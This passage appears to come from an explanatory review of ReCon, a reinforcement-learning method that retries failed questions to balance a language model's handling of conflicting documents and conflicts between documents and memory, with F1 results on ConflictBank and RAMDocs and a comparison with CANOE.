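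When the averages differ by more than a small threshold, ReCon has the model retry questions of the weaker kind that it recently got wrong on every attempt. ReCon picks a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain and came close to the right answer, cuts it where the uncertainty rises sharply, and has the model continue from there. (The printed formula for closeness favours attempts far from the right answer, which contradicts the description and is probably a misprint.) ReCon then adds the new attempts to the update. In practice, it made these extra attempts in about 90% of training steps, so they were a routine part of training.

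The next table shows word overlap with the true answer (F1) for Qwen2.5 7B on questions from ConflictBank, the dataset that also supplied the training questions.

| Training | Texts disagree | Text against memory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on both kinds together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| GRPO on text conflicts, then memory conflicts | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO on memory conflicts, then text conflicts | 79.7 | 69.2 |
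| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| Extra attempts at failed questions of either kind | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Training on one kind of question and then the other made the model partly forget what it had learned first. The best evidence for the explanation comes from the run that allowed extra attempts at either kind. It used as many extra attempts as ReCon, but only the score for disagreeing texts improved. Ma and colleagues suggest that failures on those questions were easier to repair, so the extra attempts improved the model where it was already strong.

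The improvement does not seem to come from luck or extra computation. Over three runs with different random seeds, ReCon averaged 82.7 on memory conflicts, with a standard deviation of 0.8. When every method had the same limit on attempts, it scored 82.5, compared with 74.2 for GRPO. Training took 8.6 hours instead of 7.3. On RAMDocs, a test not used in training, ReCon scored 58.0 on memory conflicts, compared with 49.2 for GRPO.

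The balance improved less in other models. The gap between the two kinds shrank from 14.1 to 11.7 points for Qwen2.5 3B and from 3.9 to 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, though both kinds improved in both models. The measure is also open to question. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that found the average size of the advantages tracks the size of the updates within one task, but not across very different tasks. Their two kinds of question share a prompt and a format, so they may be similar enough to compare.

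The same risk appeared when training on CANOE's questions rewarded only short answers and the model stopped writing summaries, but here it arises between kinds of question instead of kinds of answer. It is also harder to notice, because the average score can rise while the score on one kind of question lags behind. CANOE also trains on several kinds of question at once. Its software has access to each question's kind and could average the rewards for each kind separately, but Si and colleagues report training rewards only for all the questions together.
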